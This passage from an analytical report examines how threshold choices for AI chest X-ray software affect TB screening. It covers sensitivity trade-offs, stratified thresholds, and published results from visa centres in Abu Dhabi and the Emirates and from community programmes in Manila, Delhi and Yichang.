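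Results look much better when the people tested have symptoms. In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Using a Computer Aided Diagnosis Program*, Muyoyeta, Maduskar and colleagues (2014) tested patients with a cough in Lusaka whatever their score, and Xpert found no TB among those the software rated normal. By contrast, *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis*, a 2026 review, cites a Canadian group with confirmed TB and no symptoms, 17.5% of whom had a normal X-ray. The software would find them only if its threshold were low enough to flag people with normal X-rays.

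An authority could avoid setting a threshold by testing every applicant's sputum. Scott and colleagues estimated that in South African communities, testing everyone would lead to 65 diagnoses for every 100 people with TB, compared with 59 if only people scoring at least 5 on CAD4TB were tested. They estimated that each additional case would cost roughly $14,000 to find and start on treatment, about twice as much as each case gained by lowering the threshold from 50 to 5.

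Pooling samples would make universal testing cheaper. Testing the 100,000 applicants in pools of eight would take about 15,000 Xpert tests if only true cases produced positive pools, slightly fewer than testing each person flagged at 0.1. False positives would add more tests. But every applicant would have to cough up sputum, which many healthy people can't do. American rules would still require an X-ray, and cultures for anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious.

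### Separate thresholds by age and sex

Sung and colleagues also asked whether everyone should have the same threshold. For each of four groups, they estimated the score at which 1% or 2% of people would have a positive Xpert result.

| Group | Score at 1% risk | Score at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15 to 39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15 to 39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
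| Women aged 40 and over | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The 2% points are similar in three groups and much higher among older women, for two reasons. Men were about four times as likely as women to have TB, so the same score meant a higher risk for a man. People aged 40 and over were no more likely than younger people to have TB, but 26% of them scored 0.1 or more, compared with 9% of the younger group, probably because of other lung conditions and old TB.

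The team compared the four thresholds at 2% risk with a single threshold of 0.65, which had the same specificity of 96.1%. Sensitivity was 75.0% with the single threshold and 76.9% with the four. Among 100,000 applicants with 300 cases, the four thresholds would find about six more cases with no more false positives. With thresholds set at 1% risk, the gain was 1.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Setting separate thresholds by age alone did not consistently help.

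The gain is small because 272 of the 382 known cases scored at least 0.9, above all four thresholds. Stratifying only changes the outcome for people with middling scores, and few of the cases had such scores. An earlier analysis of the project's first 15,375 people, *Optimizing implementation of artificial intelligence-informed digital X-ray screening for tuberculosis* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2023), found that thresholds of 0.35 for men and 0.8 for women appeared to raise sensitivity from 75.8% to 81.3%. Most of that gain disappeared as the project grew. The remaining gain may be slightly overestimated, since the team chose the four thresholds using the same people they tested them on.

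### One score or one level of risk

Stratified thresholds can greatly change who has to give sputum even when they raise sensitivity only slightly. At a single threshold of 0.65, a 50-year-old woman who scores 0.75 has to give a sample and a 25-year-old man who scores 0.5 does not, although he is more likely to have TB. Under the stratified thresholds, he has to give a sample and she does not.

The Ugandan results by sex show what each approach equalises between men and women. The table rounds the 2% risk thresholds (0.52 for men and 0.81 for women) and excludes people without a valid Xpert result.

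| | Men, threshold 0.5 | Women, threshold 0.5 | Women, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Xpert among people within 0.1 above the threshold | 3.8% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| People flagged per case found | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| Share of all those screened who were wrongly flagged | 5.7% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of known cases caught | 87% | 83% | 75% |

If the threshold is the same score for both sexes, the software catches a similar share of men's and women's cases, but a woman just above the threshold is less than half as likely to be ill as a man just above it. If the thresholds are instead set at the same level of risk, men and women near their thresholds are about equally likely to be ill, but the software misses a quarter of the women's known cases. No pair of thresholds for this software could equalise every measure in the table, because TB is more common among the men. The figures for women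 near the threshold come from only a handful of cases, so the exact numbers could easily change.

The argument for using the same threshold for everyone is that two people with the same X-ray should get the same answer. A single threshold is also easy to explain and audit, and no one has to give sputum because TB is common among people of their sex or age. But the score is not a probability, so a threshold of 0.6 for everyone produces more wrong flags per case among older women than among young men, which hardly anyone would choose deliberately.

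The argument for flagging everyone at the same level of risk is that a flag should depend on the chance that it finds disease. This weighs a missed case against a false alarm in the same way for everyone, as the decision-theory rule requires. Sung and colleagues adopted it for a narrower reason, to find as many cases as possible with a limited number of Xpert tests. That reasoning suits a health project in which a sputum test is mainly a benefit. With these thresholds, some older women in Kampala miss a test that would have found their TB. At a visa centre, the same thresholds would spare many healthy older women a two-month wait. Because a flag leads to care in Kampala but delay at a visa centre, the rule's success in Uganda doesn't make it fair for visa applicants.

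Groups could also differ in how much a wrong flag harms them. If it harms a student starting a course more than it harms a retired parent, flagging both at the same level of risk still treats them unequally. An age-based threshold could make this worse, since it would flag young people at lower scores than older people.

### Thresholds by nationality

An authority that accepted the same risk for everyone would soon have to decide whether to set thresholds by nationality, because TB rates vary far more between countries than between men and women. If the software separated sick and healthy people as well as it did in Uganda, flagging people at a 1% risk would mean a threshold of about 0.2 for a country where 1 in 100 applicants had TB, and about 0.5 where 3 in 1,000 did. Where only 1 in 5,000 did, even people scoring 0.9 or more would have an average risk of about 0.7%, so most of them would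 not be flagged.

There is a reasonable case for graded thresholds. Many healthy people from low-TB countries would avoid being wrongly flagged, and the authority would no longer accept thousands of wrong flags per case in one place and hundreds in another. The United Kingdom's list of countries is already an extreme version, because it in effect sets a threshold that nobody from an unlisted country can reach. Graded thresholds would at least match actual risk more closely than that list does.

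One argument against setting different thresholds by nationality is that two applicants of the same age and sex, whose X-rays both score 0.3, would be treated differently. One would have to wait for culture results while the other could travel, only because they hold different passports. Nearly all the false positives would be people from countries with a lot of TB, many of whom are poor and often have to pay for the tests themselves. Sick people from low-TB countries would also be missed more often.

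Supporters of thresholds by nationality could reply that thresholds by sex also depend on how common TB is in a group. This is a fair challenge, and an authority that used one and rejected the other would have to explain why. Thresholds by age are easier to defend because they partly correct a fault in the software, which gives healthy older people higher scores, whereas thresholds by nationality don't correct any fault in how the software reads an image.

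Nationality is also a worse guide to risk than sex in one respect, because a national rate mostly describes people who never apply for a visa, while sex-specific rates can come from the applicants themselves, pooled across countries. An engineer who has lived abroad for ten years would be assigned the average risk of the country she left. The authority could instead use rates among its own applicants, but a lower threshold for one nationality would lead to more sputum tests and so more detected cases in that group. Unless the authority also tested a random sample of low scorers from every country, its records would exaggerate the difference that justified the lower threshold.

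If an authority wants to take risk into account, facts about the applicant are a better basis than citizenship. Recent residence, contact with a TB patient and HIV status all affect the person's own chance of being ill. A history of TB is harder to use because it raises both the risk of disease and the score of a healthy person, so it's unclear whether the threshold should go down or up. Sung and colleagues did not test thresholds based on HIV status or past TB, and recommend further work on both. Any such rule would also depend on what applicants disclose, and people who expect a lower threshold if they admit contact with a patient have a reason not to mention it.

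## Records from systems in use: visa centres and community programmes

Anyone aged 18 or over who wants to live in Abu Dhabi needs a medical examination, which normally includes a chest X-ray. At Capital Health Screening Centre, one of the emirate's visa screening centres, the technology company M42 has been testing its own software, AIRIS-TB, which would clear most of these images without a radiologist. The centre belongs to the same group of companies as M42, and the group also publishes the results.

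### A million X-rays in Abu Dhabi

AIRIS-TB separates X-rays with some abnormal finding from those without. It would report the clear ones by itself, and a radiologist would read the others with the suspicious areas highlighted. A wrong flag would affect the applicant very little, because it only sends the image to a radiologist, who would have read it anyway without the AI. The centre pays for that reading. Capital Health Screening Centre charges a fixed AED 250 per person for its standard examination, so an extra reading brings in no money. In the decision-theory example, an operator with a fixed fee preferred the higher threshold.

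M42 reported that the centre could carry out 2,000 AI-assisted X-rays a day, ten times as many as with conventional methods. At a minute per image, a radiologist would need 33 hours to read 2,000 X-rays. If the software cleared 80% of them, the remaining 400 would take less than seven hours.

M42's figures for AIRIS-TB have changed from one announcement to the next.

| Date | Share of reading the software could take over | Reported misses |
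|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Up to 80% | No TB cases in a pilot |
| September 2024 | 37% | 0.26% |
| August 2025 | Up to 80% | 1.57% overall, 0% for TB |

The first row comes from Kumar's *Abu Dhabi to ease visa applications with new TB screening process* (2024), and the second from the centre's press release *CHSC Performs 2,000 AI Chest X-Rays Daily* (2024). The third combines Zawya's *M42 announces breakthrough results for its AI-powered tuberculosis screening* with AuntMinnieEurope's *AI algorithm validated for tuberculosis screening*, and describes a study of more than a million X-rays that *npj Digital Medicine* published in July 2025.

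M42 said in 2024 that it had optimised the model to reduce false negatives, but neither that release nor the one from August 2025 gives a threshold. The second and third rows look like the same model at two thresholds. If so, at the higher threshold the software clears more than twice as many images and misses six times as many of those with findings. If 5% of a million X-rays showed some abnormality, the misses would rise from 130 to 785, and radiologists would read 430,000 fewer images, or about 660 fewer for each extra miss. This is only an illustration, since the two rows could also come from different versions of the model or different sets of images.

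The releases do not name the reference standard either. According to AuntMinnieEurope, M42 reported that radiologists missed 1.85% of abnormal images, slightly more than the software. The standard must have been some later or fuller judgement, because radiologists measured against their own original readings would have missed nothing.

M42's release limits the 0% false-negative rate to "tuberculosis-specific cases", but Capital Health Screening Centre's website broadens it to "across the dataset", which contradicts the overall rate of 1.57%. The difference matters to applicants because a radiologist reading an image for TB may also notice a tumour.

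### Zero missed out of how many

Neither M42's 2025 release nor the centre's summary gives the number of people with confirmed TB behind the 0%. Rates from similar programmes suggest that a million X-rays would include about 106 to 380 cases. *Importance of Tuberculosis Screening of Resident Visa Applicants* reports that 53 of 501,290 applicants in Muscat, Oman, had laboratory-confirmed TB, or 10.6 per 100,000. *Epidemiology and antimicrobial resistance of Mycobacterium spp. in the United Arab Emirates* cites a 2013 study that found 38 cases of pulmonary TB per 100,000 people in the country's visa screening programme.

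A result of zero misses is less certain when there are few cases. If the software truly misses a share *m* of cases, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate still reasonably consistent with the result, which is roughly 3 / *n*. The software could still miss up to 2.8% of cases if it was tested on 106, or up to 0.8% if it was tested on 380, and either rate would be excellent.

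It is less clear which cases M42 could count. Under the Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Standard for Visa Screening Program* (2023), clinics collect sputum from people whose X-rays look suspicious to radiologists. If the study's confirmed cases were found this way, the result has the same verification bias as the migrant archive, and the software only had to flag X-rays that radiologists also found suspicious.

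In the Canadian group mentioned earlier, 17.5% of people with TB and no symptoms had a normal X-ray. If the same were true of applicants with TB, 380 known cases would imply about 81 unknown ones. If the software cleared all 81, its sensitivity would be 82%, but the records would still show no misses.

The result is still impressive compared with other products' results on the same kind of test. On Gelaw and colleagues' migrant archive, qXR missed 43% of such cases at its routine default threshold. M42's model, AIRIS-TB, apparently missed none while clearing up to 80% of images. An independent team could check this by running AIRIS-TB on the same archive.

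### What the Abu Dhabi standard allows

The Department of Health's 2023 standard requires a licensed radiologist to read every X-ray, so a centre that let software clear images on its own would break it. M42 said in 2024 that AIRIS-TB was still being tested and that the department and the Abu Dhabi Public Health Center were preparing regulatory standards for the technology. The department had scheduled a revision of its screening standard for July 2026. If the revised standard permits automatic clearing without setting a threshold or a minimum sensitivity, M42 will in effect set the threshold for the emirate.

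The standard already requires two more radiologists to independently read any image that the first marks as abnormal, but nobody else looks at an image that the first marks as normal. This spares some healthy people a sputum test but does not help people whose TB the first reader misses. AIRIS-TB would remove the only human reading that most applicants get.

The standard forbids radiologists to discuss an image or see one another's findings. If all three see the same highlighted area on a flagged image, their readings are no longer fully independent. The centre could avoid this by showing the highlights only after each radiologist has recorded an opinion.

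Radiologists also see the applicant's age and sex but not their nationality. A clinic that set its software's threshold by nationality would therefore be using information that the department deliberately withholds from radiologists.

These safeguards matter because a radiologist's suspicion could stop a worker with a healed TB scar from living in the country, even though he is not ill. Clinics send their findings to the health authorities, who report new applicants diagnosed with active or old TB to the interior ministry as unfit, unless they belong to an exempt group such as close relatives of residents, diplomats or big investors.

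### Other visa centres

*Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Ray Classification at Visa Screening Centers in UAE* (2024), published by Qure.ai, describes a study that compared the company's qXR software with radiologists on more than 1.3 million visa X-rays taken in the United Arab Emirates between January 2021 and June 2022. The company reports a negative predictive value of 99.92%, meaning that radiologists agreed with the software on 9,992 of every 10,000 images it cleared.

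This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of images radiologists called abnormal. In Muscat, only 436 of the 501,290 applicants had X-rays suggestive of active TB, so software that cleared everybody without analysing any images would have had a negative predictive value of 99.91%. If radiologists in the Emirates called 5% of images abnormal, clearing everybody would have given a value of 95%, and qXR's result would be very good. The company's summary does not include the share of abnormal images, the threshold or any sputum results.

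Qure.ai calls the study retrospective in one sentence and prospective in another. If radiologists saw the software's result before writing their reports, some of the agreement may reflect its influence on them. In the company's user survey, 82% of radiologists thought that AI improved accuracy, and 88.2% noticed faster reporting. The company does not give the number of respondents, but 14 and 15 out of 17 would produce these percentages.

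Emirates Health Services, a public provider, has used AI in its medical centres for residence applicants since 2021. Aletihad's *Emirates Health Services enhances Pulmonary Tuberculosis detection with AI technologies* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 80% to 98% by 2024, and that the software analyses an image in under a minute before a radiologist finalises the report. Al Hammadi's *AI to detect TB at medical fitness centres in UAE* gives the same figures. Neither article names the product or defines accuracy.

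Accuracy usually means the share of all people whom a test classifies correctly, so it is a poor measure when almost everyone is healthy. At 38 cases per 100,000, clearing every applicant would be 99.96% accurate. Raising the threshold also increases accuracy, even though the software misses more people with tuberculosis. In the example of 100,000 applicants, accuracy is 84% at threshold A and 95% at threshold B, but B misses 33 more cases. The improvement in the Emirates may well come from better software, but a higher threshold alone could produce a similar improvement.

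Singapore uses software more cautiously. Synapxe's *Tuberculosis Screening Centre Introduces AI "Reading Assistant"* describes a tool that gives 12 medical staff at the National Tuberculosis Screening Centre a second opinion on X-rays but does not clear images on its own. According to the Ministry of Health's *Tuberculosis Screening for Long-Term Pass Holders and Frequent Cross-Border Travellers*, most applicants for long-term passes have an X-ray on arrival and periodic screening at renewal. Some applicants for the Employment Pass, which is for professionals, only have to make a medical declaration because TB is rare among them. According to slides from the Ministry of Manpower (2026), the examining clinic decides whether a migrant worker with an abnormal X-ray needs a referral to the national TB centre, so workers who are not referred do not benefit from the second opinion there.

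The changes to foreign worker screening that Malaysia's health minister announced in September 2025 centre on biometric identity checks. The Vibes' *Govt strengthens health screenings for foreign workers, closely monitors new Covid-19 variant* (2025) also reports that medical experts review suspicious X-rays. As in Abu Dhabi, the extra scrutiny goes to people whose X-rays have already raised suspicion.

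### Manila's moving threshold

The MSF project in Manila published much more about its threshold than any of the visa centres did. The team started at 25 to match the radiologists' referral rate, raised the threshold to 28 to reduce the laboratory's workload, and later raised it to 32. Carnimeo and colleagues report the test results behind the change to 32.

At a threshold of 28, the software was referring 32 to 34% of people, which the laboratory could handle. The team made the last increase, unlike the step before it, because people who scored just above the threshold rarely had TB. Of 473 samples from people scoring 28 to 31, only 7 (1.5%) were positive, compared with 12 of 347 (3.5%) for scores of 32 to 35.

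After the team raised the threshold from 28 to 32, referrals fell from 32.6% to 24.7%, and the screening yield, the share of all screened people with a positive Xpert test, fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The new threshold can explain only a small part of the fall in yield. The team found 392 cases among 7,994 people at 28 and 239 among 5,658 at 32. At the earlier yield, it would have found about 38 more in the second group. Scores of 28 to 31 had accounted for only 7 of the 340 cases (2%) known when the team made its decision, so the new threshold would explain about 6 of the 38 missing cases. On its own, it would have lowered the yield from 4.9% to 4.8%.

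Chance may account for some of the rest. Even if nothing had changed, two groups of this size would differ by at least this much about one time in 16. The project also moved between neighbourhoods, so different people came in the two periods, and fewer of the later group may have had TB. Earlier camps could already have found some of the district's cases. The study cannot separate these explanations.

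This also changes the estimate of the team's cost ratio. Comparing the two periods suggested that the team avoided about 11 tests on people without TB for each case it missed, but that calculation attributes the whole fall in yield to the threshold. The scores of people tested before the change are a better guide because both thresholds can be applied to the same group. Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed 7 cases, or about 56 unnecessary tests avoided for each missed case. That is close to the ratio of 49 behind one of the thresholds that Sung and colleagues chose in Uganda.

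At WHO's assumed price of $13 a test, the 402 tests would have cost about $5,200, or $750 for each of the 7 cases. Many health programmes would pay that to find a person with TB. The team's choice is easier to defend if staff time and the speed of results mattered more than the price of the tests.

Keeping the manufacturer's recommended threshold would have been much worse. Carnimeo and colleagues give it as 60, which would have missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%). Scott and colleagues give it as 50 for the same version of CAD4TB, which would have missed about 49 (14%). A new user who asked for the default could therefore be told either 50 or 60, with very different results.

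The least certain figure is the number of people with TB whom the software cleared. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97%, but only for people with scores above the threshold, so these figures leave out most of the cases the software could have missed. People with low scores gave sputum only if they had symptoms or a member of staff wanted them tested. People with scores of 24 to 27 gave 53 samples, one of which was positive.

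The Brazilian prison study offers a rough comparison, since TB was about as common there and researchers tested everyone. Of the men the software cleared, 0.7% had TB. If the same was true of the 5,386 people in Manila who scored below 28, the project missed about 38 cases in that period and its sensitivity was about 91%. The prison researchers used a different product and more thorough tests, so the figure for Manila could easily be higher or lower.

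### Delhi: many people, one test each

A programme in Delhi used Qure.ai's software on a far larger scale. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) summarises a study of screening camps in 349 slum areas between July 2025 and March 2026.

| Step | People | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Had an X-ray | 168,568 | |
| Flagged by the software | 18,377 | 10.9% |
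| Completed a molecular test | 16,866 | 91.7% |
| Had confirmed TB | 877 | 5.2% |

The programme invited everyone aged 15 or over, whether or not they felt ill. Staff collected sputum at the camps, which probably helps explain why so many flagged people completed the test. People who were wrongly flagged lost a few minutes and gave a sputum sample.

The Pioneer's report does not give the threshold and describes follow-up tests only for people above it, but the number of missed cases can be roughly estimated. The International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease, which took part in the programme, puts the prevalence of TB in Delhi at 747 per 100,000 in *Accelerating an end to TB in urban India*. At that rate, the 168,568 people would include about 1,260 cases. The programme confirmed 877, and the 1,511 flagged people who never completed a test might have included another 79. That leaves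 about 300 cases among the 150,191 people whom the software cleared, or 0.2% of them, which implies that the software's sensitivity was about 76%.

This estimate assumes that people who came to the camps had the same rate of TB as the whole city. Slum residents may have more TB, which would mean more missed cases, while people already on treatment may have stayed away. But 0.2% is at least plausible, because it is within the 0.1% to 0.3% that Sung and colleagues considered for people with very low scores in Uganda.

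The programme can be worthwhile even if its sensitivity is unknown, because it found 877 people with TB, many of whom might otherwise have gone undiagnosed for months. A visa authority could not make the same argument, because it uses a clear result to certify that someone does not have TB.

### Yichang: checking the software against a registry

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, found a way to count some of the missed cases without collecting sputum. They ran JF Healthcare's software on stored X-rays of 93,319 patients from hospitals and township clinics in the city of Yichang, China. They then looked the patients up in the national TB registry, to which doctors must report every case, and found that 273 had bacteriologically confirmed TB within six months of the X-ray.

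At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.35, the software flagged 229 of the 273 cases (83.9%), including all 70 (25.6%) that the radiologists had identified in their original reports. But it flagged 13,515 patients overall, while the radiologists suspected 679. The software's threshold was far lower than the radiologists', so some of the gap in cases found comes from accepting more wrong flags in order to miss fewer cases.

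The comparison also puts the radiologists at a disadvantage. They were reading X-rays of patients with all kinds of complaints, and Jiang and colleagues counted a case as found only if the report's conclusion used a term such as "tuberculosis". A radiologist who saw an infection and recommended more tests without using such a term would have been counted as missing the case. Still, three quarters of the patients with confirmed TB had an X-ray report that did not mention it, which is a serious problem.

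The published scores make it possible to price the threshold step by step, which M42's releases do not.

| Score | Patients flagged | Confirmed cases | Wrong flags per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 4,618 | 189 | 23 |
| 0.56 to 0.75 | 3,074 | 23 | 133 |
| 0.44 to 0.56 | 2,995 | 11 | 271 |
| 0.35 to 0.44 | 2,828 | 6 | 470 |

Raising the threshold from the manufacturer's 0.35 to 0.44 would have spared 2,822 people a wrong flag and missed 6 more cases. The lower threshold is therefore right only for someone who would accept at least 470 wrong flags to find one more case. TB was about as common here as in the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, so a visa authority that considered one missed case as bad as 400 wrong flags would have chosen 0.44. The true ratios of wrong flags to cases found are probably lower, because some of the flagged patients may have had TB that nobody diagnosed.

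A single threshold also performed differently within one city, catching 209 of 241 cases (87%) in township clinics but only 20 of 32 (63%) in county hospitals. Jiang and colleagues suggest that township patients tend to come later, when their disease is easier to see, while county hospitals receive more complicated cases.

They prefer to have the software screen all images and radiologists read only those it flags. This would have cut the radiologists' reading by 85.5% without losing any case they originally found. But it would find more cases only if radiologists changed their minds about the other 159 images, which they had already seen without reporting TB. The share of cases found would be between 25.6% and 83.9%, depending on how far the radiologists trusted the software.

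The software's maker supplied the algorithm and technical support. The researchers thank it as a funder but state that the funders had no role in the design or analysis. The researchers ran the software on stored images after the fact, so its flags did not affect any patient's care.

### Who could move the threshold, and in which direction

The operators wanted different things from their software, and the pressure on the threshold differed accordingly.

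| System | Main aim | Who controlled the threshold | How a missed case could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRIS-TB, Abu Dhabi | Less reading for radiologists, with no TB missed | Probably M42, as developer and part of the same group as the clinic | X-ray at visa renewal |
| CAD4TB, Manila | A manageable number of tests, then fewer tests per case | The MSF project team | Symptoms at the camp, or later illness |
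| Qure.ai, Delhi | More cases found, including people without symptoms | Not reported | Later illness |
| JF CXR-1, Yichang (stored images) | Fewer missed cases and less reading | Researchers, who kept the manufacturer's threshold | National TB registry |

In Manila, the people who chose the threshold also dealt with the laboratory, the patients and the results, so they saw its effects. Carnimeo and colleagues report that staff at first resisted a less sensitive threshold but accepted it after looking at the test results by score. Staff also told Phillips and colleagues that they needed to understand the software's limits to compensate for them. They could send someone with symptoms for a sputum test despite a low score, and radiologists could overrule the software.

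There is no sign that the visa centres held a similar discussion with applicants or outside doctors. In Abu Dhabi, a higher threshold would save M42's centre money immediately, while the consequences of a missed case would fall on the patient, the people around them and the health service. The Department of Health can end a provider's contract for breaking its standard, but missing a case while following the standard is not a breach.

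Even a careful operator has the problem described earlier, that results from flagged people mainly support raising a threshold. The Manila team raised its threshold twice, with good reason each time, and never lowered it. The data the team collected could not have provided a strong reason to lower the threshold.

### Finding the people who were wrongly cleared

The most direct check is to test a random sample of cleared people, but this is expensive where TB is rare. Suppose AIRIS-TB cleared 800,000 of a million applicants, including the 81 hypothetical cases whose X-rays looked normal. Finding even 10 of those cases would mean testing about 100,000 people. Testing their sputum in pools of eight samples, at $13 a test, would cost roughly $160,000. Many healthy applicants also could not produce sputum.

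Visa renewals are a cheaper source of evidence. The UAE government's *Health conditions for UAE residence visa* states that foreign residents must be screened for TB again when they renew. In Muscat, 63% of applicants were renewing, so a large centre sees many people more than once. When someone is diagnosed with TB at renewal, the centre could look up the software's score for their previous X-ray and ask a radiologist to read that image again.

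This would miss anyone who had left the country, and it could not always show whether the person was already ill at the first X-ray. Jiang and colleagues had the same difficulty. The software caught 86.6% of cases confirmed within three months of the X-ray, but 81.8% of those confirmed within nine months, probably in part because some patients became ill after the X-ray. They also left out 369 X-rays taken more than six months before the diagnosis, and some of these may have shown early disease that everyone overlooked. With a year or more between visa examinations, an authority would have to treat its count of missed cases as an upper limit for the people it could trace.

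Repeated screening of a whole community could produce better evidence. The Union is running a trial in Telangana, India, that will screen 250,000 people in three annual rounds, using AI-assisted X-rays among other methods. If the researchers keep the scores from each round, they can look up the first-year scores of people who fell ill in the second year.

Abu Dhabi already has most of what it would need for such a check. Clinics must report every X-ray result to the Department of Health, whose system uses each applicant's identity number to find earlier results and stops the application if one is positive or pending. The department also requires regular X-rays for two years for people with old, inactive TB, but those with a clear image have no follow-up until they renew. If the department required clinics to submit the software's score and threshold with each result, it could count the missed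 cases itself without relying on the software company's figures.
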